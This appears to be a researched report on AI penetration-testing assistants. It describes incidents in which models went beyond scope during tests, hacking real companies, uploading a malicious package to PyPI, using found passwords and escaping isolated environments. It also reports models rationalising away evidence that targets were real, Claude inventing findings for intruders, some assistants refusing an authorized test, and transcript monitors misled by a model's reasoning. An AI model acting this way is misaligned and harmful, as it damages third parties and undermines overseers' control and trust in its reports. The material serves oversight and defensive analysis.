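The Opus 4.7 row covers four runs that attacked the same company, and the table describes the most aggressive one. Mythos 5 put its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malicious code.

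In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave it internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Reuters quotes Meta comparing the incident to those other companies had already reported.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular was running that test too, and that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

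### The environment's fault and the model's

Much of the fault in the four Claude cases lay with the test environment. The internet connection was open, contrary to the prompt. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. The research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 broke its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and seven later attempts also failed.

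In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models appeared to believe that everything they reached was simulated, and realistic-looking companies are normal in such tests. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes part of the harm to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

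The evidence comes partly from showing tool outputs from the incidents to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and the research model. Both sets of copies saw signs of a real system much more often than the original models had. Separate copies of Mythos 5, each shown one output at a time, judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions. At one point it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

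Anthropic also replayed the runs from chosen points with edited evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Its stated belief that the systems were simulated therefore seems to explain its behavior poorly. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

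Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had included it in the exercise. In replays, it interacted with the company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference, but a notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A written scope would probably have prevented much of this incident, even with the internet connection open.

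The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the researchers gave it a working way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The original environment was therefore partly to blame, since it had given the model a target that was no longer there and no clear way to abandon the task.

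Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but a model can exceed its scope without a misconfiguration. AISI deliberately enabled internet access in its test. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Newer models seem to do better. In simulated tests with no solution inside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the testing software is designed to provoke bad behavior and the systems really are simulated. Anthropic is also judging its own models, but it has given METR, an independent evaluation organization, access to the transcripts and staff for a separate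 investigation.

### Enforcing the scope outside the model

The simplest way to limit scope is to state the limit in the model's instructions. Anthropic tested how well this works in replays of the Mythos 5 incident by inserting a reminder, shortly before harmful actions, that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between reminder and action | Replays in which the model stopped |
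|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder helped, but after three turns of the model's own activity it failed more often than it worked. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. In these replays the model was already on a harmful course, so a scope statement at the start of a test may work better than the table suggests. Still, a penetration test can take hundreds of turns, and the safety of a client's data should not depend on how recently the model read the scope statement.

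The harness can enforce the limit instead. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the target's address with the authorized list and refuses the call if the address isn't on it. Rapid7 checks every action this way and reports out-of-scope systems without ever probing them. The check works the same throughout a long run, even if the model is wrong about a target or text from the target misleads it.

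A harness can only check the addresses visible to it. A script written by the model may work out an address while it runs, and a permitted website may redirect the assistant to another company's server. In Debatty's trial of HexStrike AI, the tool server apparently built an out-of-scope scan itself, so checking the model's request might not have caught it.

A firewall between the assistant and the network catches these cases because it acts on the traffic itself. However, it can't always separate two companies whose websites share an address, and it can't distinguish a permitted database search from a forbidden deletion. Limits on actions need separate controls, such as a test account without permission to delete anything.

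The barrier also has to cover the targets. The internal research model reached the internet by routing its traffic through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a firewall around its own machine would not have been enough. The same could happen on a client's network, where a server the assistant has taken over may be connected to a supplier. Even a good barrier can fail. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

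Instructions are still worth writing well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Every prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet. That instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas a claim that there is no internet would then be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

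The same practices require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the challenge has a solution, since a model given an impossible task tends to look elsewhere for one. A penetration tester can't guarantee that a solution exists, because a client's system may have no exploitable weakness. The assistant therefore needs explicit permission to finish with nothing to report, and a tested command for doing so.

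### Approving every call, some calls or none

Approving every tool call gives a person the most control. In Rapid7's current system, a tester reviews and approves every dynamic test, meaning every test that the agents run against a live application. But the number of approvals adds up quickly. SickHackShark averaged 506 calls per success on hard challenges, so at 20 seconds each:

506 × 20 = 10,120 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

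Those 2.8 hours cover one flag on one website. They are spread across the whole run because that is how the requests arrive, so a person who leaves to do something else holds up the test.

Loss of attention is probably a bigger problem than the time spent on review. If five of the 506 calls are dangerous, the reviewer approves about a hundred calls for each one they should reject, and approving becomes a habit. Suppose the reviewer still catches each dangerous call 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of catching all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so at least one gets through in roughly two tests out of five. Twenty seconds is also too short to read a long script.

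No published study measures how attentive people remain while approving an assistant's calls, but related work gives reason for concern. Participants in the student contest that Tang and colleagues studied handed over more of the work as time ran short. Anthropic found that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

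Asking a person to approve only actions that change a system reduces interruptions. If one call in ten needed approval, the 2.8 hours would fall to about 17 minutes, and the reviewer would have more reason to read each request. Rapid7 classifies proposed tests as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous. It plans to let low-risk, read-only actions run automatically in some settings, while a person still approves the rest.

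An action that only reads data can also do harm. Opus 4.7 copied the email addresses of a real company's users without changing anything on the company's system. A failed login can count toward locking an account, even though it may look like a harmless check. A better rule would also require approval for opening personal data, using a found password or contacting a system for the first time. Where possible, fixed rules should determine which actions need approval, because a model that treats its target as simulated may classify a destructive action as safe.

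A second model can also screen the calls. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those that break its rules. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code prompts the user. Anthropic ran this classifier on the records of three incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to interfere with those. A screening model needs to be given the scope of the particular test, as Anthropic's practices for its partners now require.

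The acting model's explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A tired human reviewer might make the same mistake. An approval screen should probably show the target and the action before the model's reasons.

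Reviewing the record afterwards doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can't prevent damage. Anthropic found the first three incidents in late July, although the earliest of them dated from April. Its search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. A later review is still useful for checking findings and planning the cleanup, as long as something else can stop the assistant in time. Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

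For a client's live network, the evidence favors fixed limits on scope, human approval for the few actions that could cause harm, and a full review at the end. Approving every call makes more sense for a short test on a fragile system. On an isolated practice network, a later review may be enough.

### Levels of autonomy in a competition

Supervision might also affect how much an assistant finds. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared levels of autonomy in an international capture-the-flag contest for teams using language models. In the 2025 standard track, teams from the United States and Canada, the Middle East and North Africa, and India had ten days to attempt 16 challenges.

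The teams chose among three ways of working. Human-in-the-loop teams talked to a model and ran the tools themselves. Autonomous teams built an agent and could start, stop or watch it, but couldn't help it during a run. Hybrid teams let an agent work and stepped in when it got stuck.

| Way of working | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
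| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The hybrid teams did best, but there were only three of them and only two autonomous teams, too few for reliable averages. Teams able to build a working agent may also have been more skilled to begin with. The best human-in-the-loop team solved eight challenges, more than either autonomous team. The paper reports an average of 2.7 solutions per human-in-the-loop team, but its counts for individual challenges add up to 54, or 3.2 per team.

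The table also leaves out teams that solved nothing. Of the 38 teams that took part, 22 made a valid submission with at least one solution, and Xi and colleagues don't report how the other 16 divided the work. If many of them had tried and failed to build an agent, the advantage of autonomy would shrink.

The results by type of challenge are more suggestive. Autonomous teams solved none of the three challenges that involved working out what a compiled program does, while hybrid teams averaged 44%. On web challenges, autonomous teams averaged 50% and hybrid teams 33%, so a person's help wasn't always an advantage. One team's results could change these percentages considerably.

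None of this measures the effect of having a person approve an assistant's tool calls. The people in the human-in-the-loop group did much of the work themselves, and the hybrid teams stepped in to help the agent rather than to restrain it. The contest scored flags, creativity and presentation, and had no client whose systems a careless agent could damage. It offers weak support for letting an assistant do the routine work while a person helps with the hard parts, which is how Rapid7 says its system works.

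### Damage, found passwords and cleanup

An assistant can do damage while staying within its scope. The early Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable with a single wrong network setting. On a practice machine, that ends the exercise, but on a client's network the same mistake could take a working server offline. Neither a list of permitted addresses nor a firewall would have prevented the mistake, since the assistant was allowed to attack that machine.

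Password guessing can disrupt an organization even when every guess fails. Many organizations lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so an assistant that tries several passwords on every account may lock out the whole staff. Running agents in parallel makes this more likely, because each can stay below the limit while their combined attempts exceed it. The harness should keep one count per account across all agents and stop guessing well before the count reaches the limit.

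A password that works is not necessarily one that the assistant is allowed to use. It may open a system that the owner never authorized anyone to test, or belong to an account with a supplier. This applies to the early Opus 4.6, which found a password in a file on an outside machine and used it to become an administrator, and to Gemini, which used credentials it had found in public.

The review of 111 studies recommends recording more than a password's source and expiry date. According to Markovic, the researchers also want the record to include the password's owner, the target the assistant may try it on and the method it may use to check it, all before the first attempt. On the practice server with three open ports, for example, the assistant might find a password for an outside storage service in a backup file. If the record listed no permitted target for that password, the harness would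 refuse the login, and the report to the owner would state only that the file had exposed a password.

Cleanup starts during the test, because restoring a setting requires knowing its original value. According to the review, testing systems should restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy that an agent changes, and researchers should measure how well they do it. The review also recommends that evaluations track the risk of locked accounts and disrupted services, and the alerts that an attack triggers in defensive software. Most scores in published tests cover none of these.

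The assistant can't be solely responsible for cleanup. Opus 4.7 lost access to the company's system after deleting an account, so it could not have restored anything. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package, and the early Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens. A test can end at any moment, so the harness has to save the list of changes where a person can use it. The list should include changes to the tester's own machine, where some assistants install software that nobody requested.

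A backup can restore a deleted record, but no one can be sure of recalling data that has left the system. The system's owner needs to know which personal data and passwords the assistant saw, where the harness stored them, and when the testers will delete the copies. Changing the exposed passwords is usually safer than trusting that every copy is gone.

### Who is answerable

A model can't sign a contract or compensate anyone, so people and companies have to answer for what it does. In the 2026 incidents, at least two companies could have prevented the harm each time. Anthropic writes that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and read the records more thoroughly, and that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular told Sabin that it had resolved all known issues on its side. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular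 had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

A penetration test can have the same gap, because the client, the testing firm, the assistant's supplier and the model's developer may each assume that another has limited the scope. The contract should name who checks the limits before the test starts and who can stop the test, because both jobs are easy to leave to someone else.

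The main British offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorized. A tester whose assistant strays out of scope by accident may therefore not have committed it, although the owner of the other system has still suffered a break-in. A tester who saw the assistant leave its scope and let it continue would find it harder to plead ignorance.

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever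 is higher.

It is disputed whether those powers cover the incidents. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind, The Next Web reports. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model once it is on the market but not the earlier tests in which it attacked real companies. A testing firm that uses such a model on a client's network would still be accountable to the client under their contract, whatever the Commission decides about the developer.

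## Criminal use and restrictions on access

Criminals and spies now use AI penetration-testing assistants, often with little modification, to break into real systems. The AI companies' models, used as the same kind of assistant, did so by accident during tests.

### Why a testing tool also serves intruders

The owner's permission makes a penetration test legal, but an assistant can run one without it. A harness can check each address against an authorized list, but the person running the assistant writes that list. The model also has no way to confirm with the owner a prompt's claim that the test is authorized.

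Intruders can tolerate faults that would make an assistant unsuitable for professional work, because they need only one way in rather than the full list of weaknesses that a client pays for. Those who only want money can also abandon a difficult company and try another.

AI assistants save intruders labor more than anything else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labor and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. A hacktivist, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims that, in Anthropic's judgment, would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Free frameworks such as PentAGI also save an intruder the work of building a harness.

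Skill also seems to matter less. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible harm. Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28. However, Claude itself graded the users' skill, and the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so it would miss skilled intruders who hide well.

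Other costs remain. An intruder still has to pay for servers, check what the assistant reports, turn stolen data into money and avoid arrest.

### Claims about HexStrike-AI

The 2025 reports about HexStrike-AI are based mostly on criminals' own accounts. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) describes underground forum posts that appeared within hours of the tool's release. The posters discussed using it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix networking products. One claimed to have succeeded, and others offered lists of apparently vulnerable systems for sale.

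This is good evidence that criminals were interested in HexStrike-AI but weak evidence that it caused any break-ins. Attackers were already exploiting one of the Citrix flaws, so a break-in through it need not have involved AI. The claim that the tool cut exploitation from days to under 10 minutes also comes from the criminals. At one point, Check Point's own analysis says only that such a task can be "initiated" in that time, but a short summary by Check Point Research presents the reduction as fact.

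HexStrike AI proved unreliable in Debatty's trial a year later, which also makes the claim hard to accept as it stands. A capable criminal could have fixed the tool, as Gerard and colleagues did, but that would have taken some of the skill the tool supposedly replaces.

### The state-linked operation of 2025

Better evidence came that November in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built its own harness around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools over MCP. It targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

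Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the group's tactical work, though Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and decided which data to take.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings to the intruders and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False findings slowed the intruders, as they slow professional testers, but some intrusions still succeeded.

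Guru and colleagues later compared this operation with the other banned accounts. The operation used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, about as many as each of dozens of accounts they rated medium-risk, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. They attribute the difference to the harness, which let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence.

### Cairn and the 1,200 sites

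Cairn is an open-source harness of that kind, available to anyone. It directs AI agents from a given starting point toward a given goal, and the agents add what they discover to a shared record. Its author, who uses the name le1xia0, describes it as a general problem-solving engine and has written that harmful attacks are not its purpose.

Around October 2, 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge began finding Cairn control panels that their operators had left open on the internet. He could read the operators' instructions and watch the agents work. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that one of these operators, a Chinese speaker, broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

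The campaign began on September 25, and by mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites, according to the fuller version of the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The operator's instructions came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland estimated that the models had used about $5,000 worth of tokens:

$5,000 ÷ 1,200 sites ≈ $4 per site attempted

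100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8% of sites breached

$5,000 ÷ 100 breaches = $50 per breach

The $50 covers only the models, not the servers or the operator's time. It also depends on the number of real breaches, which is uncertain because the count draws on records the agents wrote. Some victims confirmed an incident. Deere said it had responded to one and had no indication that the intruder had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and two smaller businesses also acknowledged breaches. Cummins was still investigating. Reuters could not establish how much data the operator had taken.

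Even if half of the reported breaches were false, each real one would have cost $100, which doesn't change the economics much. The labor saving is larger. Successful intrusions typically took about 23 hours, so 100 of them represent 2,300 hours of work, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. The agents completed them in about three weeks, along with more than a thousand failed attempts.

In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) describes what appears to be the same campaign. He counts over 1,100 attack projects on 14 panels. Reuters' slightly higher total may be due to its later cutoff. Fagerland describes the operator as a group, while Reuters describes one hacker. He believes the group wanted lasting access to online shops and payment systems so it could make money from them later.

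### Other campaigns

At least three other security companies have documented misuse of Cairn. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) covers an investigation by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations. They gained access to systems or data at 10, including a US teachers' union with more than a million member records. Many of the targets worked on semiconductors, defense or human rights, and Unit 42 assessed with moderate confidence that the purpose was intelligence collection linked to China.

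Ten of 19 is a much higher success rate than 8%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Unit 42's attackers chose particular organizations and tried again at some that had resisted. Someone had also gathered information about at least one target in advance, so the AI did not do all the work.

Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity, because the weaknesses were of familiar kinds. A case Amazon investigated fits this conclusion less well. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cairn agents spent nearly a full day failing to break into university servers in East Asia, then found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in medical imaging software. The operator had supplied only a list of addresses and a goal, and later stepped in for one session.

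These cases probably overrepresent careless operators, because Fagerland and Amazon both got their information from panels without passwords. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the panels he found and assumed that states secure theirs, but Amazon linked its open panel to a Chinese-nexus group. Fagerland also found many panels that seemed to belong to legitimate testers, which exposed their clients' weaknesses to anyone who looked.

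Intruders use other assistants too, so Cairn's prominence may also be partly due to its open panels being easy to find. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on attacks with CyberStrikeAI, one of the systems that Peng and colleagues compared. CyberStrikeAI had a middling score in their study, where it ran on an older model, so a middling score on practice challenges does not show that a system is harmless.

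### Four kinds of restriction

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but an honest tester and a lying intruder may describe the same job in the same words. In the 2025 operation, the intruders told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. The attackers in Unit 42's investigation also claimed to have authorization, and neither Zhipu's GLM nor DeepSeek's models refused. Assistants can also refuse legitimate work, as Claude Code and MAPTA did with the authorized university test.

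Account monitoring tracks a user's behavior over time, which can reveal an attack whose individual steps seem innocent. Sustained activity eventually exposed the 2025 operation. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it identified them, but some intrusions had succeeded by the end. The company has since added safeguards to its most capable models to block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive.

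Monitoring works less well when an attacker uses someone else's account. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an intruder who used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Monitoring doesn't work at all when an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, unless someone else can see the traffic.

With vetted access, a developer gives approved users abilities that it withholds from the public, as OpenAI does with its specialized model GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders do work that the company's safeguards might otherwise block because attackers do it too. Vetting establishes who the user is, but not whether each target's owner has agreed to a test. An approved tester can still go beyond the agreed scope, and a thief can take over an approved account.

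Finally, a developer can remove attack material from a model's training data. Like trained refusals, and unlike monitoring or vetting, this still has an effect after the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took back about a sixth of the improvement:

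(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 9.5 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 17%

The small effect is not surprising, because much of an assistant's ability comes from general skills such as writing code and interpreting error messages. Users can also put specific knowledge back by training the model further, as in the *KaliBench* study, or by giving it documentation. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can try to restore what the company removed.

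### The dispute over open tools

One argument for open tools is that a comprehensive penetration test can cost more than a school or small shop will pay. Many of the weaknesses in Unit 42's cases were of kinds that a cheap authorized test could plausibly have found before attackers did. Public code also lets outsiders examine how an assistant works, and Peng and colleagues could include only systems with public code in their study.

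The reply is that defenders benefit only if they run the tools and repair what they find, while an intruder needs no budget approval and doesn't have to fix anything. Cairn was also free to the companies in the Reuters report, but its availability evidently did not protect them.

Supporters of openness can also argue that withdrawing a harness would achieve little. Copies would remain in circulation, and general coding agents already do as well as most purpose-built systems on web challenges. Guru and colleagues, however, consider the harness to be what made the 2025 operation so dangerous. The disagreement is partly about the task, since a coding agent may be enough for one website, but a campaign against hundreds needs software to assign targets and track progress. Withdrawing Cairn would therefore presumably hinder intruders, though such software is ordinary enough that a coding agent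 could help them write a replacement.

The case for restriction is stronger for the newest models. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardest range suggests that an intruder limited to older models would be at a real disadvantage against a well-defended network. Restricting access for even a few months would give network owners time to use the better model to find and fix weaknesses.

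Anthropic argues against withholding such models altogether, because the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defense. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from the 2025 operation. Vetted access is a compromise between the two positions, but it probably burdens people who do legitimate work and can't easily prove it, such as students and independent researchers. That burden seems easier to justify for a model with no public equivalent than for a harness that intruders can copy or rebuild.

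### Evidence on attackers and defenders

Some evidence suggests that restrictions slow attackers. All of the malicious cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. This is consistent with the safeguards working, but Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The attackers described by Unit 42 apparently switched to a stronger DeepSeek model for targets that had resisted a weaker one. If intruders seek out better models, denying them the best ones should hinder them at least somewhat.

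However, intruders who lose access to one model can switch to another. All 25 operations in Unit 42's investigation ran on Chinese models, so no ban by Anthropic or OpenAI would have stopped them. The open-weight models that Koyalwar tested did, as a group, at least as well as Anthropic's closed ones on practice websites, so losing access to Claude may not hinder an intruder much on simple targets. The campaign that Reuters reported appears to have used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, so account monitoring did not prevent it either.

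The record of banned accounts can't settle the question. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts medium-risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second. Intruders may be becoming more dangerous despite the bans, or the increase may be partly due to Anthropic getting better at detecting the dangerous ones. The record also doesn't show whether banned users gave up or moved to another model.

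There is less evidence that restrictions hinder defenders. The two refusals in the university study came from a single test of 2025 models. Moonshot's removal of training material presumably hinders defenders as much as attackers, because it applies to everyone who uses the model. Published capability tests don't help much, because AISI switched off the safeguards for its runs on Zero Energy. Repeating those runs with the safeguards on, using both an ordinary and a vetted account, would show how much time and money each kind of user loses.
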